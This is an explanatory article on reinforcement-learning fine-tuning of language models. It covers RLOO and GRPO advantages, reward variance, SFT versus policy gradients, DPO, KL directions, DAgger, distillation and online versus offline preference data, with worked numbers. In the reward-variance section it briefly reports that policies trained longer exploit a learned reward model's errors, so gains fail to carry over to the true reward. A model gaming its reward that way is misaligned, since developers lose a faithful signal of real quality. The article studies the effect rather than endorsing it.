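REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) replaces the value model with extra samples. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient algorithm. In RLOO, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others, hence "leave-one-out". Suppose the policy writes five responses to A, and two are good. For a good response, one of the other four is good, so the baseline is 0.25 and the advantage is 0.75. For a bad response, two of the other four are good, so the baseline is 0.5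 and the advantage is −0.5. Because each baseline excludes the response's own reward, subtracting it doesn't change the average gradient.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced, also compares responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the average reward of the whole group from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.55 (with the usual correction for small samples), so the advantages are about 1.10 and −0.73. Like RLOO, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Its standard version puts the KL penalty in a separate loss term instead of subtracting it from the reward.

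Including a response's own reward in the group average is harmless, although it seems to break the rule about baselines. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.6 and −0.4. Lambert shows that multiplying such values by G/(G − 1), where G is the group size, always gives the RLOO advantages, and this constant factor changes only the size of the step. Here the factor is 5/4, which turns 0.6 into 0.75 and −0.4 into −0.5.

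Dividing by the standard deviation changes the balance between prompts, and researchers disagree about whether it helps. Chang and colleagues calculate that in a group of 16 responses with a single success, the success has an advantage of 3.75 whether it beat the others by a full point or by a tenth of a point. When the grading is unreliable, a small accidental difference counts as much as a real solution. They trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, once with the division and once without it. On held-out questions, the run without the division led at every comparison, scoring between 55.8 and 64.8, while the run with it scored between 49.7 and 58.7.

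*Olmo 3* also omits the division, because dividing gives extra weight to prompts that are almost always or almost never solved. Lambert points out that omitting it also takes the extra weight away from a hard prompt on which only one response in the group succeeds, which can be the most instructive prompt in the batch. The comparison in *Rufus-Air* is a single pair of runs on a task with noisy rewards, so it supports dropping the division in that setting more than in general.

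### Rewards that barely differ

In the example, the slope for each prompt is D(x) × p(1 − p). With rewards of 1 and 0, p(1 − p) is also the variance of the reward across the policy's responses to that prompt, which is 0.24 for A and 0.16 for B. The slope depends on this variance because the policy learns from differences in reward between responses. If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the policy doesn't learn to favor one response over another. *Olmo 3* therefore removes groups with identical rewards from the batch.

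The variance can be small because the policy nearly always gives responses of the same quality. If a good response to A had a probability of only 0.01, the slope for A would drop from 0.18 to about 0.007. The variance can also be small because the reward model gives nearly equal scores to good and bad responses. With rewards of 0.55 and 0.45, the reward model would still rank every pair correctly, but the slope for A would fall from 0.18 to 0.018.

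Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this is a general property of language models. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward r(x, y) over the responses y that the policy generates to a prompt x. This differs from the variance of the sampled updates, which a baseline reduces. High reward variance is helpful because it means the reward model gives different rewards to the responses the policy is likely to write.

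Razin and colleagues' main theorem gives the minimum time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. This minimum is proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so with everything else equal, a variance 1,000 times smaller makes it ten times longer. The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks towards zero as the reward variance does. They prove that the higher derivatives shrink too, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly once training starts and keeps the policy close to its starting point for a long time. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Training on samples could behave differently, so they also tested the theorem by experiment.

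Multiplying all the rewards by a large number would raise their variance, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even on a common scale, a reward model can have low variance if it gives very different scores to responses that the policy hardly ever writes but similar scores to the ones it usually writes. Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because it counts how many pairs the reward model ranks correctly and ignores how far apart their scores are.

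In the main experiment, a strong existing reward model supplied the "true" reward in place of human judgment. The researchers trained five reward models of varying accuracy on its preferences. They made a sixth by squeezing the true rewards together without changing their order, so it ranked every pair correctly but had low variance. They used each one to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO. The perfectly accurate reward model had a variance of 0.111, and the true reward rose significantly more slowly under it than under the less accurate ones. The reward model with the highest variance, 0.630, ranked only 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly.

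After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not hold in general. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

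Training on one of the less accurate reward models even beat training directly on the true reward during the first couple of passes. But with longer training on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, as the policy began to exploit the reward model's errors.

In a further experiment with publicly available reward models, one model had the highest reward variance for every policy tested, and policies trained on it made the largest gains in the reward they were trained on. But it often scored the worse response higher, and those gains did not carry over to the true reward. The reward model that produced the largest true gain also differed between starting policies, because each policy generates different responses for the reward model to distinguish.

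## How does this differ from supervised learning on fixed responses?

In supervised learning, developers finish the training data before training begins. For language models, each prompt usually comes with either one target response, as in SFT, or a preferred and a rejected response, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO).

| | SFT | DPO | Policy gradient in RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored with each prompt | One target response | A preferred and a rejected response | No response |
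| Who writes the responses | A person or another model | Usually an earlier model | The current policy |
| Do the responses change as the policy changes? | No | No | Yes |
| What pushes bad responses down | Only the rise of the target | A separate term for the rejected response | Negative advantages |

### The two gradients side by side

SFT minimises the average of −log π_θ(y\*|x), where y\* is the target response. Each step moves the parameters in the direction

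E[∇log π_θ(y\*|x)], with x and y\* from the dataset

while the policy gradient from the previous section is

E[r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)], with x ∼ D and y ∼ π_θ(·|x)

Both formulas contain the direction that makes a response more probable. Davis and Recht (2025) remark in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that most reinforcement learning for language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model generates the outputs. The same code can make both updates. For SFT, it gives each stored response a weight of 1, and for reinforcement learning, it weights each sampled response by its advantage.

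Probabilities add up to one, so making the target response more likely in SFT makes other responses less likely. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the amounts for a single token. The target token's logit rises in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other token's logit falls in proportion to that token's own probability, regardless of the token's quality.

The difference matters when a prompt has several good answers. Suppose the policy has three possible responses to prompt A, each with its own logit. Two are good and have probability 0.2 each, and the third is bad and has probability 0.6. If the dataset contains only the first good response, the SFT gradient for the three logits is +0.8, −0.2 and −0.6. The policy gradient, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, is +0.12, +0.12 and −0.24. Adding the SFT gradient to the logits lowers the second good response's probability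 from 0.20 to about 0.17, while adding the policy gradient instead raises it to about 0.24.

### Responses the policy rarely writes

Suppose a developer uses the good responses in the running example, which have probability 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B, as fixed targets. The log-probability of a good response has slope 1 − p with respect to the logit, so the SFT gradient is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 for A's logit and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 for B's. The policy gradients were 0.18 and 0.04, which are the SFT values multiplied by p, the probability that the policy writes a good response itself.

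The extra factor makes little difference for B but a large one for a prompt that the policy usually gets wrong.

| Probability of a good response to A | SFT gradient, 0.75 × (1 − p) | Policy gradient, 0.75 × p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.007 |
| 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.068 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.068 |

At p = 0.01, the SFT update is at its largest and the policy gradient update is almost zero. SFT can teach the policy a response it almost never produces, because the answer is already written. In reinforcement learning, the policy has to sample a good response before training can reinforce it, and a group of 16 responses to A would contain no good one about 85% of the time. This is one reason to run SFT first. Davis and Recht point out that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, fine-tuning on correct answers makes no progress, whatever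 the algorithm.

SFT and the policy gradient thus differ in who writes the response and in how much weight an improbable response gets. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) changed only the weight. They kept the written targets but maximised each target token's probability instead of its logarithm, which gives a slope of p(1 − p), the same as the policy gradient's in the example.

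The better objective depended on how much probability the model gave the target tokens before training. On puzzles with words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, the models' average probability was about 0.01. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 35.2% of these puzzles after ordinary SFT and none after training with the other objective. On mathematics, a related model gave the target tokens an average probability of 0.81. Its average score on five benchmarks was 22.7 after ordinary SFT and 36.5 after training with the other objective. On medical questions, where the average probability was about 0.5, the two objectives performed about equally well.

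Li, Qiu and colleagues attribute the mathematics result to noise. They argue that when a strong model assigns very low probability to a token in a written solution, the token is often an arbitrary choice of wording, and training the model to copy it does harm. All the runs used written targets, so the comparison shows that the weighting matters even when the policy doesn't have to produce the answer itself.

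### SFT rewritten as a policy gradient

The SFT gradient can also take the form of an average over the policy's own responses. Suppose that the target response earns a reward of 1/π_θ(y\*|x) and every other response earns 0. If the reward counts as a fixed number during the update, the policy gradient for one prompt is

Σᵧ π_θ(y|x) × [reward of y] × ∇log π_θ(y|x) = π_θ(y\*|x) × [1/π_θ(y\*|x)] × ∇log π_θ(y\*|x) = ∇log π_θ(y\*|x)

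which is the SFT gradient. In the example, a good response to A would earn 1/0.4 = 2.5 and change A's logit by 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5. This happens in 30% of episodes, and 0.30 × 1.5 = 0.45, as before. If the probability of a good response were 0.01, its reward would be 100.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Generalization of SFT* that this reward makes training unstable and causes the model to overfit rare examples, because it is zero for everything except an exact match and largest when the matching response is least likely under the policy. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds that the variance is unbounded as the target's probability approaches zero.

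The variance argument applies to an algorithm that samples from the policy until the target appears. SFT reads the target from a file, so the factor 1/π cancels against the probability of sampling the target, and in the example no single update changes a logit by more than 1. Wu and colleagues call the reinforcement-learning form only a "theoretical lens". *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes the same gradient without the large reward, as off-policy learning in which every teacher token has an advantage of 1.

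Wu and colleagues' remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the policy's probability for that token. Since p × ∇log p = ∇p, this is equivalent to the objective that Li, Qiu and colleagues tested, and it turns the 0.45 for A back into 0.18. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, the average score on five benchmarks was 15.9 before training, 18.0 after SFT and 31.6 after DFT. When Wu and colleagues multiplied by the probability of the whole response instead, the score was 15.8, because a long response's probability is so small that it leaves almost no training signal.

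As the table above suggests, DFT is poorly suited to teaching facts that the model doesn't know, because it relies on the model's existing probabilities. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

Treating SFT as reinforcement learning has also led to the opposite correction. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that SFT has no baseline, and uses the model's current success rate on each question, p, as one. The advantage of a written answer is then 1 − p, so training puts more weight on questions the model usually fails, whereas DFT puts more weight on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. The reinforcement-learning form of SFT is mathematically correct, but it doesn't settle how to change SFT.

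Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect SFT and RL through their objectives rather than their gradients. They show that SFT on curated data, such as responses that passed a filter, maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound follows from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is the policy's probability for a response divided by its probability under the model that generated the data.

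Suppose the good responses to A came from a policy that wrote them 40% of the time. When the trained policy also writes them 40% of the time, the bound equals the true expected reward on A, 0.4. When the trained policy writes them 90% of the time, the bound is 0.4 × (1 + log(0.9/0.4)) ≈ 0.72, while the true expected reward is 0.9. SFT's objective becomes a worse substitute for the expected reward as the trained policy moves away from the policy that wrote its training data.

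Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving more weight to responses that have become more likely under the policy. According to *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), they keep the weights between 0.2 and 1.8. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* proves that DFT also has a tighter bound than SFT, but its experiments show that the policy drifts from the reference distribution during DFT, which loosens the bound again and makes training less stable.

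### Learning from a preferred and a rejected response

SFT has no way to mark a response as bad. Preference data do, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on them directly. They began with the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, which gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives

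r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is impractical to calculate because it runs over all responses. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. The remaining part, β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), is the policy's implicit reward, written r̂(x, y). With y_w for the preferred ("winning") response and y_l for the rejected ("losing") one, the DPO loss is

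−E[log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))], with (x, y_w, y_l) from the dataset

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with the policy's implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. A step that reduces it follows

β E[σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) × (∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x))]

The bracketed term on the right raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it is close to 1 when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order and close to 0 when they put it in the right order by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

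At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is σ(0) = 0.5. In the running example, the slopes of the two log-probabilities with respect to A's logit are 0.6 and −0.4, and their difference is 1. With β = 0.1, the gradient for A's logit is 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.04. If A had a probability of only 0.01, the slopes would be 0.99 and −0.01, and the gradient would be the same. DPO can therefore learn even from a response that the policy almost never writes, because the dataset supplies it.

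In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same best policy. If labelers choose the good response in 73% of comparisons, the average DPO gradient reaches zero when the implicit rewards differ by 1, which is the reward gap that the Bradley–Terry model gives for 73%. But if the good response wins every recorded comparison, as can happen in a finite dataset, no gap brings the gradient to zero, and the loss keeps falling as the policy moves further from the reference model. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note that the KL constraint in DPO holds only at the optimal solution and doesn't restrain the policy before it gets there. In their view, this is why DPO overfits more easily than PPO.

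The loss also depends only on the two stored responses. Suppose both begin with probability 0.10, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.08 and the rejected one to 0.02. With β = 0.1, the loss improves from 0.69 to 0.63, although the preferred response has become less likely. The 0.10 of probability that the two responses lost has gone to responses outside the dataset, which could be better or worse than either. Raheja and Pochhi list this effect, likelihood displacement, among the failures of training on fixed preference data. In RLHF, the policy samples responses more often as their probability rises, and the reward model scores them.

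The responses in a DPO dataset usually come from a language model. In the original recipe, the SFT model writes two responses to each prompt and labelers compare them. Rafailov and colleagues expected many developers to reuse public datasets whose responses came from an unknown model. For those datasets, their method first fine-tunes the reference model on the preferred responses, to bring it closer to the model that wrote them.

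### Two directions of KL divergence

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on which one supplies the samples. With π\* for the distribution that wrote the targets,

- the forward KL divergence is the average of log(π\*(y|x) / π_θ(y|x)) over responses from π\*, and
- the reverse KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ(y|x) / π\*(y|x)) over responses from the policy.

SFT minimises the forward KL. As *Distill Where You Fail* explains, only the term −log π_θ(y|x) in the KL depends on θ, and its average over the targets is the SFT loss. A dataset of finished responses is enough to estimate that average.

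RLHF minimises a reverse KL, though its objective doesn't look like one. If π\* is now the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, then for each prompt

E[r(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π\*)

Since Z(x) doesn't depend on θ, raising the penalised reward is the same as lowering the reverse KL from the policy to π\*. Estimating this KL requires responses from the policy.

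If the policy can match π\* exactly, both divergences are zero and the direction doesn't affect the final result. When it can't, the two directions lead to different compromises. Suppose π\* gives three responses the probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the policy can represent only two distributions.

| Distribution the model can reach | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out: 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
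| Concentrated: 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL favours the spread-out model, which covers both common responses but gives the rare one a third of the probability. Reverse KL favours the concentrated model, which nearly always gives a response that π\* also gives but loses half the variety. Researchers call the first behaviour mode-covering and the second mode-seeking. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that forward KL penalises low probability on anything the target distribution often produces, while reverse KL applies penalties only to what the policy generates.

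The direction of the KL divergence can be chosen separately from the source of the text. When another model supplies π\*, its next-token probabilities can be compared with the policy's after any prefix. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) gives formulas for both directions, on dataset text and on text generated by the policy.

### Errors that compound

During SFT, the model predicts each token of the target response from the response's earlier tokens. In use, it continues from tokens it generated itself. After one unusual token, the text may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes a further mistake more likely.

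Researchers first analysed this problem in robotics and games, where a program learns to imitate an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the damage. Suppose that a task has T steps and that each step has a cost between 0 and 1. In the states that the expert visits, the trained policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the steps. Then

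total cost of the policy ≤ total cost of the expert + T²ε

The square comes from two factors of T. The policy has T chances to leave the expert's path, so the probability that it does is at most Tε. After that, nothing is known about its behaviour, and up to T steps can each add 1 to the total loss.

The quadratic growth can occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a model learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item. When the model runs on its own predictions, an error carries forward until a second error cancels it. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the paper's formula gives about 29 wrong items, compared with 1 if the model always saw the correct previous item.

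Ross and colleagues' own algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects training data from the states that the learner reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to imitate the recorded actions.
2. The current policy performs the task, with its own mistakes.
3. The expert labels every state that the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. These labels join the dataset, a new policy learns from all the data so far, and the process returns to step 2.

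For at least one of the policies this produces,

total cost of the policy ≤ total cost of the expert + uTε_N + a constant

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The error ε_N is the lowest average loss that a single policy can achieve over all the states the successive policies visited. With 100 steps, an error of 1% and u = 1, the middle term is 1, whereas T²ε is 100.

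This bound needs more assumptions than the first. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the simplest version of the proof assumes unlimited samples in each round. The loss must be bounded, strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point), and at least as large as the error rate. If a single mistake can ruin the whole task, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over ordinary imitation disappears.

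The bounds apply to language models only loosely. The loss of a neural network isn't convex in its parameters, and a token that differs from the target may be a harmless synonym. A model that corrects its mistakes can also do much better than the worst case. Even so, a long response gives the model many chances to reach a prefix that the dataset of fixed responses doesn't cover.

The policy gradient partly addresses this. Like DAgger, it trains on prefixes that the policy reached, but it learns from a score, whereas DAgger learns from the correct next action. Asking a person for the right next token after every prefix would be far too slow.

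### Rejection sampling

Some methods apply a supervised update to the policy's own responses. In rejection sampling, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model or automatic check selects the best, and the policy trains on them with the SFT gradient. Wu and colleagues built one of their datasets this way. A model generated four responses to each of 100,000 mathematics questions, and a program kept the correct ones, about 140,000 of the 400,000.

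In the running example, suppose the policy writes one response per prompt and a developer keeps the good ones. A then makes up 0.60 of the data instead of 0.75. The SFT gradient on the kept pairs is 0.60 × 0.6 = 0.36 for A and 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08 for B. These values are twice the policy gradient's 0.18 and 0.04 because half of all responses passed the filter. With rewards of 1 and 0, the first SFT update is therefore a policy-gradient update with a larger step.

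The two methods start to differ as soon as the policy changes. A's share stays at 0.60 in the stored responses, but it would change with the policy in fresh samples.

The result also depends on how the developer treats prompts with several good responses or none. Davis and Recht analyse one version that averages over the good responses to each prompt and skips prompts without any, and another that keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of good responses. The second version maximises the average logarithm of the success probability, whereas the basic policy gradient maximises the average success probability. The gradients for the example are as follows.

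| Sampling rule | A's logit | B's logit |
|---|---|---|
| One response per prompt, used if good | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Four responses per prompt, averaged over the good ones | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Sampling until a good response appears | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The last row is the same as SFT on written targets, so enough sampling can replace the written answers. But if good responses to A had a probability of 0.01, getting each one would take 100 attempts on average. Davis and Recht note that even ordinary SFT could be done by sampling until the policy happened to reproduce the target word for word, though this would be impractical.

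They see no general reason to prefer the logarithm or any other increasing function of the success probability. If a policy is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly, doing so maximizes all of these functions, and the choice among them mainly affects which prompts get the most weight during training.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the teacher model plays a part similar to DAgger's expert by scoring each token that the student writes. *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the advantage of each token as

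log π_T(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_S(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

with π_T for the teacher and π_S for the student. The advantage is positive when the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does. On average, the method minimises the reverse KL from student to teacher. It therefore has the same form as the KL penalty in RLHF, with the teacher as the reference model and no other reward.

Suppose the student gives the three tokens of a response the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, and the teacher gives them 0.25, 0.8 and 0.9. The advantages are about −0.69, +0.69 and 0, so training makes the first token less likely and the second more likely. Both models give the whole response a probability of 0.18, so a single score comparing those two probabilities would be zero and would not show that the models disagree on the first two tokens.

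The teacher can also supply its probabilities for tokens that the student didn't sample. A full comparison of the two models would need the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary after every prefix. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes a common shortcut, which compares the models only on the tokens to which the student assigns the highest probabilities at each position. The paper's experiments used the top 16.

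With several teachers, the direction of the KL changes the student's target. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the best student under reverse KL follows a weighted geometric mean of the teachers' response probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. Under forward KL, the best student follows their ordinary weighted average. For example, if one teacher gives three responses the probabilities 0.80, 0.02 and 0.18, the other gives them 0.02, 0.80 and 0.18, and both have equal weight, forward KL leads to 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18, so the teachers' top choices remain the most likely responses. Reverse KL leads to about 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42, which favours the only response to which neither teacher gives a very low probability. The multi-teacher method in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids this blending by sending each prompt only to the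 teacher for its field.

On-policy distillation shares some of the policy gradient's difficulty with rare answers because the student writes the responses. Suppose a teacher gives a good response to A with probability 0.9 and the student does so with probability 0.01. The reverse-KL gradient for A's logit is about 0.05, roughly seven times the policy gradient's 0.007, because the teacher's signal is very strong on the few good responses and also makes the bad ones less likely. Training on the teacher's responses would give a gradient of 0.75 × (0.9 − 0.01) ≈ 0.67.

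## Does training on the model's own responses work better?

Training on the model's own responses usually works better if the model already writes fairly good ones. In most published comparisons, online preference training, which collects new responses from the current policy along the way, beats offline training, which uses a dataset finished in advance. But some weaker models learned more from fixed responses, and in one set of experiments, changing how offline training used its data made it work as well as online training.

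### From the comparisons of 2024 to later ones

Three studies from 2024 found advantages in training on the model's own responses. Tang and colleagues found that both online and offline methods lose quality when the policy moves too far from the reference model, and that offline methods lose more. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they also found neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data a convincing explanation for the difference. Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) cites their work as evidence that online methods can reach better results, but need more computing and longer training and are less stable. It also cites their finding that DPO on fresh responses closes much but not all of the gap to PPO. Tajwar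 and colleagues also found on-policy sampling generally preferable, according to *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025).

PPO and DPO differ in their loss, the role of the reward model and the source of the responses, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the source. Later studies ran the same method on both the model's own responses and responses from a fixed dataset.

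Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to follow instructions. They used DPO, GRPO and KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only individual responses marked good or bad. Other models wrote the responses for the offline runs, and the policy wrote them for the online runs. Both used the same prompts, learned reward model and number of training examples, and the online runs had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as the offline runs. The comparison did not match computing time, and online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as offline GRPO.

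*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) also used learned rewards. The researchers first used DPO to train Pythia-1.4B to summarise forum posts. In the on-policy runs, the current policy wrote two new summaries of every post in each of five rounds, and a reward model picked the better one. The fixed-data runs made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, on-policy training strongly improved both reward and win rate, while fixed-data training levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

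They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat with several methods. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length. The model's win rate before this training was 32.0%.

| Method | Fixed responses | Fresh, round 1 | Fresh, round 2 | Fresh, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 (3 passes) | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 (3 passes) | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 |
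| REBEL | 33.9 (5 passes) | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 |

Preference distillation trains on the reward model's probability that one response is better than the other, rather than on a winner and a loser. REBEL trains the policy to match the difference between the two responses' rewards.

With DPO, one round of training on fresh responses did not beat three passes over fixed ones. On-policy training took the lead in rounds 2 and 3, when an already improved policy generated the responses. But in the summarisation experiment, where the number of passes was equal, the on-policy runs also had five times as many different responses and labels. A run with five times as many responses from the initial model would show how much of the gain comes from having more data. Liu and colleagues matched the number of examples, but their fixed responses came from other models, so neither study completely isolates the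 effect of fresh sampling.

A method that trains on fresh responses can still have other faults. REBEL's win rate fell from 43.8 to 42.9 between rounds 3 and 5, as Kim and colleagues had predicted. REBEL penalises distance from the previous round's policy, not from the original model, so it counts the same reward again in every round. In the running example, with β = 1, the best policy after one round gives a good response to A with probability 0.64. After five rounds that probability is 0.99, although 0.64 is still optimal under the original objective. When Kim and colleagues subtracted the reward already reflected in the policy, the win rate kept rising through round 5, to 44.1.

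### Coverage

One explanation for the advantage of fresh responses is that a fixed dataset may contain too few of the responses that a better policy would give. Suppose the starting policy gives a good response to a prompt with probability 0.01, while the target policy, the best one under the KL-penalised objective, does so with probability 0.5. Two responses from the starting policy include one good and one bad with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.02. A labeler can compare good with bad only in these mixed pairs, so about 98% of the labels contain no information about the difference. Half of the pairs from the target policy would be mixed.

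Kim and colleagues measure coverage with a number C, which compares how much the features of responses vary under the target policy and under the policy that supplies the samples. A large C means poor coverage. If the only feature is whether a response is good, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a good response. With p at 0.5 under the target policy and 0.01 under the sampling policy, C is 0.25/0.0099 ≈ 25. If a first round of training raises the sampling policy's p to 0.10, C falls to about 2.8. The second round's comparisons are then much more informative, which improves the next update. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

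They prove a lower bound for any method that learns only from n labelled pairs sampled from the starting policy. Leaving out constants and the number of features, there are always tasks on which

error in the policy's parameters ≥ √(C/n)

so reaching an error of ε takes about C/ε² comparisons. On-policy DPO needs about ln(R/ε) rounds, each with a batch the size of C or R²/ε², whichever is larger, where R limits how far the starting policy can be from the target. Here C is the worst value within that distance. With C = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, the fixed dataset needs about 100,000 comparisons. On-policy DPO needs about four rounds of 4,900, or roughly 20,000. The omitted constants can be large, so these figures illustrate how the two costs grow and do not predict the cost of a real run.

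The proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that the policy's logits are a linear function of fixed features. On-policy DPO also needs around C comparisons in its first round, so fresh sampling doesn't remove the problem with rare responses described in the previous section.

The lower bound does not show that fixed data is worse in general, either. If another model wrote the stored responses, C depends on that model's coverage, which may be better than the policy's own. Kim and colleagues also analyse a mixture in which half of the samples come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen in advance to cover every feature. In theory, this mixture needs only two rounds, however poor the starting policy's coverage. But the fixed distribution has to be calculated separately for every prompt, so the method is not yet practical for language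 models.

Tang and colleagues' doubts about coverage concerned the data that offline methods train on, while Kim and colleagues follow how the sampling policy's coverage changes from round to round. The steady gains in Kim and colleagues' table fit this account, but the larger number of labels could also explain them, and Kim and colleagues did not measure C for the language models.

### When fixed responses did better

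Sun and colleagues found that the better source of response pairs depends on the starting model. They trained five models with DPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using either fixed pairs from the dataset or on-policy pairs generated by the model being trained. The same learned preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pair. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round. The last column shows how often PairRM preferred the model's own responses to the stored ones before training.

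| Starting model | Before training | After fixed responses | After own responses | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 22% |

(The paper's formula for the last column has the two sources the other way round, but its decision rule only makes sense with this reading.)

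Training on fixed responses worked better wherever PairRM preferred them to the model's own. Sun and colleagues divide preference training into two stages. In the first, the model's own responses are too poor for it to learn much about good ones by comparing them, and it benefits from varied examples. In the second, the model can already produce good responses and gains more from comparisons between high-quality ones.

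Zephyr moved from one stage to the other. After a first round of training on fixed responses, a second round on its own responses raised its win rate to 33.3, while a second round on fixed responses raised it only to 23.8. Two rounds on its own responses gave it a win rate of 19.2. The order of the data therefore mattered a great deal, and the best order resembles the usual practice of doing SFT before reinforcement learning.

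To separate the effect of the responses' quality from that of their source, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than the UltraFeedback responses but less varied. In the first round, the Llama responses raised the length-adjusted win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own responses (5.6) and much less than UltraFeedback (12.7). In a second round, after a first round on UltraFeedback, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses and 3.0 for more UltraFeedback. Without the length adjustment, the Llama responses did as well as Zephyr's own in that round, with win rates of 37.0 and 36.9. Much of the apparent benefit of on-policy data at this stage could therefore come from better responses, regardless of which model generated them.

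The evidence is strongest for Zephyr. For each of the three weakest models, the results from the two sources differed by only a point or two, and Pythia got worse with both. The test based on PairRM's preferences also failed once. After a first round of training on its own responses, Zephyr's responses won 58% of comparisons, but fixed data improved it by 8.5 points and its own responses by only 5.5. The pattern was similar with SLiC-HF, another method for learning from pairs, except that Llama's win rate fell sharply, to 12.7, when it trained on fixed data first and then on its own responses.

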